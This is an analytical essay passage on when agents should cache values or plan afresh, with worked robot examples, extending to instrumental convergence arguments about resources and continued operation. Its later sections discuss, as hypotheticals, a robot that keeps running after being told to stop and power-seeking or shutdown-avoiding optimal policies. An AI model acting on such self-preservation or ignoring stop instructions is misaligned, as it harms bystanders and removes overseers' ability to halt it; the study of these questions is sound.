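### Planning only when the answer is worth the delay

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* fixes both problems by comparing the benefit of planning with the reward the agent gives up while it plans. The agent plans to find the value of an action only if

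VPI > R × τ

R is the agent's average reward per second, and τ is the planning time in seconds. VPI is the value of perfect information, or how much the agent's choice would improve on average if it learned the action's exact value. For the robot, R is 0.1 and τ is 20, so the right-hand side is 2 units, the same as the saving s.

The method for calculating VPI comes from Dearden, Friedman and Russell (1998), in *Bayesian Q-learning*, who used it to decide when a learning program should try an action it knows little about. Learning an action's exact value can change the choice in two ways. The action that seemed best may turn out to be worse than the second best, or some other action may turn out to be better than the one that seemed best. Let E₁ be the expected value of the action that seems best, E₂ the expected value of the second best, and x the true value of the action in question. The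 gain from learning x is

- for the action that seems best: E₂ − x if x is less than E₂, and otherwise 0
- for any other action: x − E₁ if x is more than E₁, and otherwise 0

The agent doesn't know x before it plans, so it averages the gain over all the values x might have, weighting each by its probability:

VPI = Σ P(x) × gain(x)

Suppose in the robot's experience, a top-up is worth nothing on a quarter of afternoons, 12 units on half and 24 on the remaining quarter. The average is 12, while staying at work is worth 10, so going to the dock seems best. If planning showed that the top-up was worth 12 or 24 today, the robot would go to the dock anyway and gain nothing from planning. If planning showed that it was worth nothing, the robot would stay at work and be 10 units better off. VPI is therefore 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 units. This is more than 2, so the robot should plan.

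Suppose the value of staying at work also varies, and is 6 units on a quarter of afternoons, 10 on half and 14 on the remaining quarter. Only a value of 14 would change the robot's choice, and the robot would then gain 14 − 12 = 2 units. The VPI is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so computing this value by planning isn't worthwhile. The robot can use the cached value for one option and compute the other's value by planning.

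All of this uses only the stored probabilities, so the agent can apply the rule without planning first. If the uncertainty about one option follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the expected values of the two options differ by d, then

VPI = σ × φ(d/σ) − d × Φ(−d/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. The table gives some results in units of reward. The robot should plan where the figure is above 2.

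| Uncertainty (σ) | Options equal (d = 0) | d = 2 | d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.99 | 3.07 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 2.39 | 1.53 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The rule compares s with pL for a single decision, just as the payoff formula does for many decisions. In the rule, s is R × τ, and VPI is an estimate of pL based on the agent's own uncertainty.

### What the rule explains about overtrained animals

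As an animal gains experience, σ falls, and planning eventually stops being worthwhile. The 2011 paper simulated rats that pressed a lever for food that later became unpleasant. After 40 training trials, VPI was still high enough to make planning worthwhile, so the rats were still planning, and their probability of pressing the lever dropped at once to 50%, the same as for the other available action. With 240 trials, the rats stopped planning after about 100, so they kept pressing the lever when the food became unpleasant.

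The lever delivered nothing during the test, so the simulated rats' average reward fell, and they had less reward to lose by taking time to plan. The cached values of the two actions also drew closer together, which raised the value of perfect information (VPI). Eventually VPI exceeded the reward lost by planning, and the rats planned again and stopped favoring the lever.

Animals and people also seem to deliberate less with practice. Rats learning a maze pause at junctions and look each way, but they do this less after long training. People new to a task take longer to choose when there are more options, but after enough practice the number of options hardly affects how long they take. The model reproduces both patterns, but it predicts that beginners' decision time will rise in proportion to the number of options, and in experiments it rises more slowly.

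The rule also gives a different reason why animals with two good options keep planning. The model gradually forgets old experience, so σ never falls to zero. If two levers deliver equally valuable foods, d is close to zero, and even modest uncertainty makes planning worthwhile. Behavior stayed sensitive to the value of the food after extensive training, both in the simulation and in an experiment with rats.

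Daw and colleagues' rule and the VPI rule predict the same result when the foods are equally valuable, but their predictions differ when one food is clearly better. Under Daw and colleagues' rule, the rats should keep planning because their experience is still spread over two actions. Under the VPI rule, they should form a habit because the better lever's value is so much higher that more information is unlikely to change the choice. According to the 2011 paper, no known experiment had tested this difference.

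The VPI rule also fits the stakes experiments. Making one round worth five times as much multiplies VPI by five in that round but barely changes the average reward rate, so people should plan more in that round. If the stakes rose this much in every round, both sides of the inequality would grow fivefold, and people should plan no more than before.

### When planning isn't perfectly accurate

The rule assumes that planning always finds the true value, which the paper calls a strong assumption. It is least plausible at the start of a new task. At that point the cache contains almost no information, so VPI is high and the rule favors planning. But the planner has almost no information either, so the agent would do better to try something and see what happens. The paper argues that this phase is short, because planners make good use of each experience and can also learn by looking around or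 from instructions.

Even in a familiar task, VPI is only an upper limit on the benefit of planning. In the earlier example, the robot gained 2.5 units on average by discovering which afternoons made the top-up worthless. If its planner detects only 70% of those afternoons and makes no other mistakes, the benefit is 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 units, which is less than the 2 units that planning takes. The robot should therefore use the note.

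A more serious problem is that the agent calculates VPI from the cache's own uncertainty. If the family moves the heavy vacuuming to the mornings, the note becomes wrong, but the robot's record of past afternoons is as consistent as ever. VPI stays low, so a robot following the rule trusts the note just when it should stop using it. The simulated rats had this problem too, since the change in the food didn't affect their cached values or their confidence in them. An agent that relies on this rule therefore also needs a way to notice changes, or a schedule for checking its cached values even when VPI is low.

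### Planning a few steps, then using the cache

An agent can also combine the two methods within one decision. Daw and colleagues had mentioned this possibility, and Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, tested whether people do it. In their model, a person simulates the next k steps and then adds a cached value for everything after that. With k at 3, the value of an action is

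r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³ × (cached value at the state reached)

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards expected on the first three steps and γ is the discount factor. If k is 0, the agent acts purely from the cache. If k is large enough to reach the end of the task, the agent plans everything.

Planning a few steps ahead before using a cached value limits the harm from stale values. A robot that plans three steps ahead accounts for a sofa in the hall if its model of the house includes the sofa. If the cached value of the state it reaches after those steps is wrong by 10 units, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the estimate is off by only about 7.3 units.

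To choose k, the agent can check whether planning one more step ahead is worth the extra time. The robot in the earlier search example needed about 1.25 seconds to plan eight steps ahead, 5 seconds for nine and 20 seconds for ten. If it loses 0.1 units of work for each second it plans, adding the ninth step loses about 0.4 units and adding the tenth loses another 1.5. If each of these steps would improve the robot's choice by 1 unit on average, it should plan nine steps ahead and use cached values from there.

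Keramati and colleagues tested the idea with a three-stage game. Players first chose between two pictures, each of which usually led to one of two second-stage screens but led to the other 30% of the time. There they chose between two more pictures, which led with the same odds to one of four final screens. Only one final screen held a reward at any time, and the reward moved to another screen after about five rounds on average.

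The strategies differ in what players do after an unlikely event. Suppose a player picks picture A, reaches its usual second screen, and then unexpectedly lands on the final screen with the reward. That final screen is easier to reach through the other picture, B, so a player who plans the whole route will switch to B. A player who plans one step and then uses cached values will notice only that A's usual second screen led to a reward, and will pick A again. If the unlikely event happens at the first stage instead, so that A leads to B's usual screen and then to a reward, the player who plans one step will switch to B, while a player acting purely from habit will repeat A.

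Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. The model that best fitted each group mixed planning the whole route with planning one step and then using cached values. Neither group seemed to use pure habit for the first choice. The group with less time relied more on the one-step strategy, as expected if people plan less deeply when time is short. At the second stage, where only one step remained, the average weight on habit was 0.59 in the group with less time and 0.37 in the other. People who relied more on cached values at one stage also tended to do so at the other.

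The groups were small. The hurried group showed more of the one-step pattern after rewarded rounds, but there was no detectable difference between the groups after unrewarded rounds. The hurried group also played 500 rounds instead of 350, and practice alone can make people rely more on cached values, so time pressure may not explain the whole effect. The evidence that people combine planning with cached values is stronger because it appears in both groups. Players who planned one step and ignored everything after it would have had no reason to prefer either picture, since the first stage never gave a reward.

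### How often to refresh

Refreshing cached values on a schedule protects the agent from changes it fails to notice. The following derivation uses the terms of the payoff formula to illustrate how to set the schedule.

Let λ be the number of times the agent uses the cached value per step. For the robot, a step is one afternoon. Let h be the average number of relevant changes in the world or the task per step, and q the chance that such a change alters which choice is right. The agent refreshes the value every T steps, and each refresh takes planning worth s.

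After t steps without a refresh, the chance that the value has become misleading is about hqt. The agent uses the value λ times per step and loses L whenever it misleads, so its expected loss at that point is λ × hqt × L per step. This loss grows steadily from zero just after a refresh to λhqLT just before the next one, so its average is half the final figure. Adding the refreshes themselves, the total cost per step is

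C = s/T + λqLhT/2

The refresh term falls as T increases, and the staleness term rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T* = √(2s / (λhqL))

and a cost of √(2sλhqL) per step.

Suppose the robot uses the note every afternoon (λ = 1), something relevant changes on one afternoon in a hundred (h = 0.01), and half of these changes reverse the right choice (q = 0.5). With L at 10 and s at 2 as before, T* is √80, or about 9 afternoons, and the robot loses about 0.45 units per afternoon, compared with 2 if it planned every time. Caching with refreshes is still far better after adding 0.1 units for looking at the note.

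| Refresh every | Cost of refreshing | Staleness loss | Total per afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 afternoons | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| 9 afternoons | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 27 afternoons | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The robot needs only a rough estimate of h. Because T* depends on the square root of h, overestimating h by a factor of nine makes the robot refresh three times too often, which raises the cost only to 0.74.

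Planning at every use costs λs per step, so caching with refreshes is better when √(2sλhqL) is less than λs, which simplifies to

λ/h > 2qL/s

The left side is the number of uses per change, which is 100 for the robot's note. With these figures, the right side is 5.

The derivation requires many uses and few changes between refreshes. The example has 9 uses and 0.09 changes, so the derivation works well there. At the break-even point, the formula recommends a refresh after every two uses, which is too few for an average over many uses to be accurate. If we count evenly spaced uses one at a time, the condition for caching becomes λ/h > qL/s, which is half as strict. An agent close to the break-even point should compute the exact sum before deciding not to cache.

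Ling and Mi (2004), in *An Optimal Trade-off between Content Freshness and Refresh Cost*, derived the same square-root formula for stored copies of web pages. In their model, a page changes at random times, and each change the copy misses adds a penalty that grows with the time since that change. The best refresh interval is √(2 × refresh cost / (rate of change × growth rate of the penalty)). Replacing the growth rate of the penalty with λqL gives T*. Ling and Mi also proved that random refresh intervals can't do better than the best fixed interval, so an agent gains nothing by randomizing its schedule.

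Since λ is under the square root in the formula, a cached value that the agent uses four times as often as another should be refreshed only twice as often. *Age of Information* (2020), a survey of research on keeping data up to date, describes a matching result in which the best refresh rate for stored content is proportional to the square root of its popularity.

Under the formula for T*, the agent should refresh a value more often as h rises, but it should stop caching the value once it changes too quickly. *Information Freshness in Cache Updating Systems* (2020) finds a similar cutoff when a system can make only a limited number of updates. The best policy may never update the files that change most often, because a new copy would soon be out of date and the same update would keep a slower-changing file fresh for longer.

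### Refreshing after a surprise

An agent that notices some changes can refresh less often. If the robot detects three-quarters of relevant changes, perhaps because the family reports them, and refreshes the note at once, then h for the remaining changes falls to 0.0025. T* doubles to 18 afternoons, and the total cost falls from 0.45 to about 0.24 units per afternoon, including the extra refreshes.

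*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to agents built on language models. The agent should replan when the expected improvement over its existing plan exceeds the cost of planning. Paglieri and colleagues expect this improvement to grow as the old plan ages and to jump after a surprising observation. Their agents cache plans instead of values, but deciding when to refresh is much the same.

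Paglieri and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, on a search through a partly hidden network and on Crafter, a simple Minecraft-like survival game. The agents planned at every step, at fixed intervals, or never. In both tasks, an intermediate interval gave better results than either extreme. Saving time can't explain this, because both tasks paused while the agent planned. The researchers suggest that frequent replanning makes behavior unstable, since an agent with imperfect plans may switch between subgoals or retrace its steps.

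The refresh formula can include this instability in s. If each refresh of the battery note also disrupted the robot's work by 2 units, s would be 4 and T* would rise from 9 afternoons to about 13.

An agent can also learn when to replan instead of calculating it. Paglieri and colleagues trained a smaller model first on examples that included plans, then by reinforcement learning in the game Crafter, with rewards for progress and an optional penalty for plan length. The model learned to make a plan, follow it for a while and replan when necessary. It also learned faster than a similar model trained without plans and reached difficult goals more consistently. The training covered only one game, so it isn't clear whether the model learned to tell when plans go out of date in general or only how long they last in Crafter.

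### Plans that expire before they are finished

A fresh plan can also be out of date by the time planning ends. In *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World*, Thomas, Shimony and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened with a program that finds routes among moving obstacles. On a map from a benchmark collection, the plan expired before planning finished in 0.6% of problems. On two harder maps, the figures were 10.8% and 11.1%, although planning took only milliseconds. An agent that replans when its plan expires may find that the new plan has expired too, and can get stuck at the start forever.

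The problems were deliberately crowded with obstacles, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary tasks. But the program knew in advance how every obstacle would move, so the results show that planning can mislead an agent even when its model of the world is perfect. If the household robot takes 20 seconds to plan a route past a restless dog, the dog will probably have moved before the robot sets off, so a cached habit of waiting by the wall might work better.

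Thomas and colleagues solve the problem by planning in advance for every possible start time and storing the results. They give the example of a robot that has to deliver a meal but doesn't know when the chef will finish cooking it. The fast road takes 10 minutes and the slow road 20, but a train blocks the fast road from 3:20 to 3:40. The crossing is a minute from the restaurant, so the robot should take the fast road if it leaves before 3:19 and the slow road if it leaves between 3:19 and 3:29. After that, it should take the fast road and, if necessary, wait for the train to pass. Once the robot has stored these three plans and their times, it can choose the right one as soon as the meal is ready.

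Lookups took almost no time in the experiments, but the set-up, K, took a long time. Given 100 seconds of computing, the program planned for all start times in the next 100 seconds in 35% of problems on the map where ordinary planning was easiest, and in 36% and 81% on the other two. The stored plans also depend on the timetable, so they become stale if the train is late.

In a fast-changing world, an agent often has to choose between an old cached value and a new plan that is already slightly out of date. The planning delay lowers L, as other planning mistakes do, so caching looks better when planning is slow relative to changes in the world.

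### Behavior that outlives its purpose

The main sign of a bad rule is behavior that persists after its purpose has gone, though some persistence is normal even under a good rule. If the robot refreshes its note every 9 afternoons, it will make useless trips to the dock for an average of 4.5 afternoons after a change that makes charge worthless. Those trips lose 45 units, but such changes are rare, and planning every afternoon to prevent the trips would lose more than it saved.

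A single outcome-devaluation test therefore can't show whether an agent manages its cache well. On the afternoon after the change, both a robot that refreshes on schedule and one that never refreshes will drive to the dock. The experimenter has to keep watching to see whether the trips stop by the next scheduled refresh, or sooner if the agent has learned of the change. A robot still making the trips after 30 afternoons has lost 300 units because it didn't do a refresh that takes 2 units.

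## When caching pays for resources, information and continued operation

The robot needs charge whether it is vacuuming, carrying laundry or fetching things from the cellar. Some things are useful for an even wider range of aims. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, even if their goals look harmless. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

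In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named a version of this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the thesis, some things raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These convergent means include resources, information and continued operation.

The thesis leaves open whether agents plan afresh or rely on cached values. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull. Filing a tax return serves many human goals, but we wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to do it. Someone who files after thinking about the fine is planning afresh, while someone who files because they feel uneasy every spring until the form is sent is relying on something more like a cached value.

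Convergent means matter in nearly every task, so the recurrence n is high and the set-up effort K soon becomes negligible. Caching their value is then worthwhile only if each use gains something, because a high n multiplies losses as well as gains.

### The three means in the payoff formula

Suppose the robot has 100 jobs ahead and could store a rule for each of the three means: get more charge and supplies, look before starting, and keep running. The numbers in the table are assumptions and use the same units of reward as before.

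| Means | Recurrence (n) | Saving (s) | Staleness loss (pL) | When its value reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | 60 | 2.0 | 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 | The robot has enough for the jobs that remain |
| Information | 80 | 1.0 | 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 | Looking takes more than the answer is worth |
| Continued operation | 20 | 1.5 | 0.01 × 200 = 2.0 | The task is finished, or someone has told the robot to stop |

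With a checking cost of 0.1 per use and no set-up cost, the rule for resources gains 60 × 0.9 = 54 units and the rule for information gains 80 × 0.6 = 48. The rule for continued operation loses 20 × 0.6 = 12 units, although it is the most reliable of the three.

Caching the value of continued operation loses because its rare mistakes do so much damage. Suppose a cleaning robot's brush has caught the cable of a lamp, and someone tells the robot to stop. If it keeps running to finish the room, it pulls the lamp off the table and loses 200 units. One such mistake in a hundred uses is enough to cancel the saving from caching.

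A stop instruction is at least easy to detect. Suppose the robot also checks whether anyone has told it to stop, which doubles the checking cost to 0.2 but catches nine in ten of these cases. The staleness loss falls to 0.2, and the rule gains 20 × 1.1 = 22 units. A similar check for resources is harder to build, because the robot receives no signal when it has enough cleaning fluid for the month.

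The robot's continued operation matters at every moment, but few of the robot's choices affect it. So the rule, like the battery note, needs a signal for when to consult it, such as one from a sensor that detects the edge of a stair.

All this assumes that the robot's reward counts the broken lamp. If the reward counts only finished jobs, the robot loses nothing by ignoring the instruction, so L is zero for the robot but still 200 for the family. Refreshing the rule wouldn't help, because the robot would also choose to carry on if it planned again. An instruction to stop reverses the value of continued operation only for an agent whose aims give the instruction some weight.

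The value of information can change from positive to negative even when nothing has gone wrong. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, cites a theorem by I. J. Good that free information never makes an expected-utility maximizer worse off on average, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. But information is rarely free. Suppose the robot takes 20 seconds, or 2 units, to look into an upstairs room before packing its tools. If there is a one-in-four chance that this changes its plan and gains 12 units, the expected gain is 3 units, so the robot should look. If it looked five minutes ago and nothing has changed, it loses 2 units by looking again.

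The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes rarer cases in which the usual drives for resources and self-preservation are reversed. An agent might aim to use as few resources as possible. If two agents share a goal, the less capable one might destroy itself so that the other can pursue the goal unhindered.

### The sign and the amount

A cached value for a convergent means can record whether more of it is better (the sign) and how much effort more of it is worth (the amount). The sign stays the same across most tasks, while the amount depends on the task and on how much the agent already has.

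Suppose the robot records 100 afternoons on which its battery reached half charge. As before, a trip to the dock takes 10 units of work.

| Value of extra charge | Afternoons | Right choice | Loss from going to the dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | Go | 0 |
| 12 | 40 | Go | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | Stay | 6 |
| 0 | 8 | Stay | 10 |
| −2 (battery too hot) | 2 | Stay | 12 |

Extra charge does harm on only two afternoons, so the sign of its value is very reliable. Its average value is about 13 units. A robot that caches this average goes to the dock every afternoon and is wrong on 35 of them. Its average loss is 2.54 units per use, which is more than the 2 units of planning it saves.

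Caching only the sign avoids most of these mistakes but saves much less planning. Knowing that more charge is better doesn't give the robot a number to compare with the 10 units of work it would give up, so it still has to plan before deciding whether to make the trip. The sign is enough only when the robot can gain charge without giving up any work, as when one of two equally long routes runs over a charging pad.

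It is better to cache an amount that varies with something easy to observe, such as "about 8 units for each room still to vacuum". Suppose counting the rooms takes 3 seconds, which reduces the saving to 1.7 units, and the rule is wrong on five afternoons in a hundred, losing 10 units each time. After subtracting 0.1 for checking and an average of 0.5 for errors, each use gains 1.7 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.1 units.

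The value of a subgoal can also change in size over time without changing sign. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) notes that agents prefer to acquire resources sooner, partly because they can then use them for longer. Suppose a spare battery would save the robot 5 units of work a day and takes 200 units to obtain. With 100 days of work left, the battery is worth 500 units and the robot should get it. With 30 days left, it is worth only 150, so a robot that still relies on the old figure would get the battery and lose 50 units.

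Philosophers criticizing the convergence thesis have drawn similar distinctions. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes the claim that something would be useful from the claim that it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many aims, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one, because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take to get. Knowing that something has positive value is enough to show that it would be useful, but showing that it is rational to pursue also requires knowing how much value it has.

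Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents may pursue something without pursuing it to an extreme. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. *Rational agents have universal drives* describes a chess robot that wants computing power, as well as money for chess books and tutors. The paper concludes that the robot's goal motivates it to break into computers and rob banks. This is plausible if the robot cares only about chess. An agent with other aims would still find money useful, but it would give up less to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about states, which may seek power without destroying every rival because they also place some value on people who live elsewhere.

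Tarsney proves that if a resource makes an agent more effective at everything, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will take it when it gives up nothing by doing so, and will accept a small enough risk to get it. How small the risk must be depends on the agent's aims.

Sometimes even the ranking of two kinds of power depends on those aims. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can have either a veto or a boost. A veto lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the others equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's chance to a half and leaves each of the others at one in six. The veto is better for an agent that likes three of the outcomes, because it guarantees one of them, while the boost gives only a five-in-six chance. The boost is better for an agent that likes just one outcome, because it gives a one-in-two chance of getting it, while the veto gives one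 in three. The two agents therefore can't use the same cached ranking of the veto and the boost.

### How often the sign holds

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to prove that the sign usually holds. In its model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. The paper defines "most" reward functions by taking any reward function and considering every way of shuffling its numbers among the states. An action tends to be optimal if it is optimal for at least as many of these shuffles as the alternative is.

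They proved that keeping options open tends to be optimal in this sense. Suppose that, ignoring the names of the states, going right leads to every future that going left does, and perhaps to others. Suppose also that the agent can't reach either set of states in any other way. For each shuffle that makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces a shuffle that makes right better. Right is therefore optimal for at least as many shuffles as left.

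A related result covers shutdown. Suppose a robot can settle in any of nine rooms or switch itself off permanently, each of these ten states has a different reward, and the robot cares only about its long-run average reward. It will choose the state with the highest reward. If we shuffle the rewards among the states, that state is "off" in one shuffle out of ten, so a cached positive value for staying on has the right sign 90% of the time. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. If the rules stay the same but the scoring changes, avoiding immediate death is still optimal for most ways of scoring.

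Turner and colleagues prove less about resources. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also give an example where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because they define power using an average, which a few very high values can raise. Caching an average value causes the same problem. If extra charge is worth 100 units on one afternoon in five and nothing on the others, its average value is 20. A robot that caches this average goes to the dock every afternoon, although the trip is useless on four out of five.

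Gallow reaches a more skeptical conclusion by imagining a superintelligent agent with random desires. The agent may care about everything that happens, including what it does along the way, so it might as easily dislike acquiring resources as like having them. In any choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either, so the sign would be no better than chance. Gallow also points out that if an agent wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the milk.

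When more choices follow, Gallow does find biases. The agent tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance or allow more choices later, and in many simple cases it tends to prefer actions that preserve its desires. Suppose it can take today's prize or wait and choose from nine others. If its liking for each prize is drawn independently from the same distribution, today's prize is its favorite one time in ten, so it waits 90% of the time. This agrees with the result for the ten states above.

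But an agent that prefers more choices may risk its survival to get them. Gallow imagines an agent that can choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if the agent survives. Since playing can lead to more choices, the agent is more likely to play. In a comment on a draft, Gallow added that plans for seeking power are more numerous but less predictable, so some of the agent's biases favor these plans and others count against them, and it is hard to tell which are stronger.

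Thorstad argues that counting shuffles is a poor guide to real agents. Suppose we replace the single "off" state with 90 idle states in which the robot counts sheep, and the robot can move among them but never leave. An idle state now has the highest reward in 90 of every 99 shuffles, so by this count the robot should usually choose to count sheep. If a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, then the original count wasn't a good guide either. Thorstad also notes that someone who prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her isn't just lucky to have that preference, even though swapping the two values would reverse it.

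These disagreements are mostly about agents whose aims we don't know. Cappelen and colleagues note that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance of those aims. A robot deciding whether to cache a value can use its own record instead. If extra charge did harm on two afternoons in a hundred, that record is better evidence about the robot's own p than a count over every possible reward function.

The theorems and Gallow's results also concern agents that reason without using time or effort. An optimal policy already includes the best action for every state, and Gallow's agent always chooses the best action without having to search for it. The results are therefore relevant to p, the chance that a stored value misleads the agent, but not to s, the planning it saves, so even if staying on is right nine times in ten, storing that fact may save no planning.

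Ignoring the time spent reasoning also makes options look better than they are. Gallow mentions that choosing among more options takes more deliberation. A fifth choice at each step would lengthen the robot's ten-step blind search from 20 seconds to about 186, which adds almost 17 units to the penalty for planning time. More options can therefore make a bounded agent worse off, even if they could never hurt an agent that reasons without penalty.

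### Conditions for and against caching

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) argues that an AI system needs certain means only when it has an end, a long horizon and a particular environment. Whether an agent benefits from caching the value of those means also depends on its circumstances.

| Condition | Main effect in the formula | Caching |
|---|---|---|
| Many varied tasks | Raises n | Favored |
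| Long chains from means to end | Raises s | Favored |
| Pressure to act at once | Raises s | Favored |
| Slow change | Keeps p low | Favored |
| A fixed endowment | Reduces n to almost zero | Not favored |
| Saturation | Raises p | Not favored |
| Penalties for acquisition | Raise p or L | Not favored |
| Cheap planning | Lowers s | Not favored |

Varied tasks give a general means more uses, but make it harder to predict how much it is worth in each task. Variety therefore favors caching only the sign of its value, or an amount that adjusts to the task.

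Pressure to act quickly favors caching only if it increases the harm from time spent thinking relative to the harm from mistakes. If every second of the robot's work became three times as valuable, s, m and L would all triple, and caching would still stop being worthwhile at a p of 0.19. Caching gains an advantage when delay itself does harm, as when the robot's battery is failing on the cellar stairs.

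An agent whose supply of a resource is fixed has no decisions to make about acquiring more. A robot powered by a ceiling cable never has to decide whether to charge, and an AI agent with a fixed computing budget for each task can't get more. Either might still benefit from a cached value to guide how it uses what it has.

An agent can weigh a cached amount against a penalty it knows about, as the robot did with the detour around the sofa. A robot that has cached only the sign, "more is better", has no amount to compare with the penalty, so it keeps going to the dock. If the robot doesn't know about the penalty when it chooses, even a cached amount will mislead it.

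### When planning is almost free

Convergent means may be least worth caching when the reasons they are useful are most obvious. In an example from Stuart Russell that Tarsney cites, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, which a capable planner sees at once. Suppose the robot needs only half a second to work out that it should stay operational, so s is 0.05, while checking a stored note still takes a full second, so m is 0.1. Each use of the note loses 0.05 units, even if the note is always right. After 1,000 uses, the robot is 65 units worse off, including 15 for set-up.

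This objection gets stronger as agents improve. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognizing what is instrumentally useful, and to change their subgoals routinely as they learn more. Such an agent could seek resources and continued operation in every task without storing a value for either. In an example from Thorstad, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was asked whether it would collect keys without opening chests in a game that rewards only opened chests. It replied that hoarding unused keys would be counterproductive. A model may not play a game the way it says it would, but the example suggests that recognizing a means to a goal can take very little reasoning.

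The main reply is that recognizing a means is much easier than deciding how much effort it deserves. The robot may need half a second to recognize that charge is useful but 20 seconds to decide whether the trip is worth 10 units, so caching the value of charge still saves almost 2 units.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a reason to expect that weighing options will continue to take a lot of computation. Even someone buying an ordinary product could consider its price, safety, reliability, looks and many other qualities, which are hard to score and may interact. In open environments, the combinations multiply so quickly that no physical computer could evaluate them all. Heylighen concludes that this rules out the standard scenario of instrumental convergence, because no agent could compute the utility function it assumes.

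But the same premise supports caching, because an agent that can't trace all the consequences has the most to gain from a stored substitute. In Heylighen's account of animals, a bitter taste is one such substitute, since it makes an animal spit out a berry without first working out whether the berry is poisonous. Heylighen argues that language models have no such built-in motive to preserve themselves, and whether training gives them one is a separate question.

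This reply has a weakness, because the amounts are also the part that goes out of date. In the record of 100 afternoons, caching an amount was worthwhile only when the robot adjusted it to the number of rooms left.

The objection also assumes that the agent stops to think, but agents make many choices without deliberating. Suppose the robot makes 5,000 small choices a day about how to move, such as which side of the hall to drive on or where to wait between jobs. Thinking for half a second before each would take 42 minutes and lose 250 units. Without that thought, the robot may often end up waiting far from the dock.

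A slight preference for staying near the dock, built into the routine that controls the robot's movements, would need no separate check. If this preference gained an average of 0.2 units on 20 movements a day, it would add 4 units a day and within four days make up for the 15 units used to set it up. The benefit comes from better choices, since the robot wouldn't have planned these movements anyway. But without a check, the preference would remain even if the family later powered the robot by a cable, and the robot would keep waiting near a dock it no longer needed.

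### Whether planning gets cheaper faster than checking

If a cached value almost never misleads, whether it stays worth using depends on whether the effort of planning falls faster than the effort of checking. If both fall tenfold, a saving of 2 units and a checking effort of 0.1 become 0.2 and 0.01, and the cache still saves a net 0.19 units per use. If only planning effort keeps falling, the saving eventually drops below the effort of checking, and the cache is no longer worth using.

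A value that sometimes misleads is more vulnerable, because faster computing doesn't make a wasted trip any shorter.

| Change | Saving (s) | Checking cost (m) | Staleness loss (pL) | Net gain per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| Planning and checking ten times cheaper | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| Planning alone forty times cheaper | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.55 |

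With these figures, the cache stops being worthwhile once planning and checking each need only about a quarter of their original resources. So even if checking improves as fast as planning, the cache can become a net loss unless the stored value also becomes more accurate.

However, agents may use faster computing to take on harder problems. For the robot, looking just one step further ahead would use up a fourfold increase in speed and leave s at 2. There will be less reason to cache if faster agents mainly do the same tasks in less time, but if they take on longer projects with more steps between means and end, weighing those means could take as long as it does now.

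There is little direct evidence about which is happening. In the plan-caching system of Zhang and colleagues, reusing a plan saved about 40 times as much time as it took to extract a keyword. But language models did both the planning and the extraction, so faster models would speed up both. The ratio also comes from whole plans for financial questions. It would be much lower for the conclusion that an agent has to keep running to finish its work, because working that out may take no longer than looking it up.

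It is therefore too strong to say that caching is "nearly always worthwhile", even for means that are useful in almost every task. The claim is most plausible for small choices that an agent makes constantly and without thinking, where having more seldom does harm. It is also reasonable for amounts that the agent can adjust using something easy to observe, as long as working out the exact answer remains slow. It is least plausible for the bare fact that resources or continued operation are useful, if the agent is already deliberating and can see this. For example, a robot deciding whether to spend 200 units on a spare battery gains almost nothing from a cached note that batteries are useful. It should instead count the days it has left to use one.

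## Whether training makes AI agents cache in this way

Training could produce a cached value without anyone writing a note, such as a slight preference for waiting near the dock, built into the routine that controls the robot's movements. Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program called a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If robots that wait near the dock score slightly higher, training will tend to strengthen that preference.

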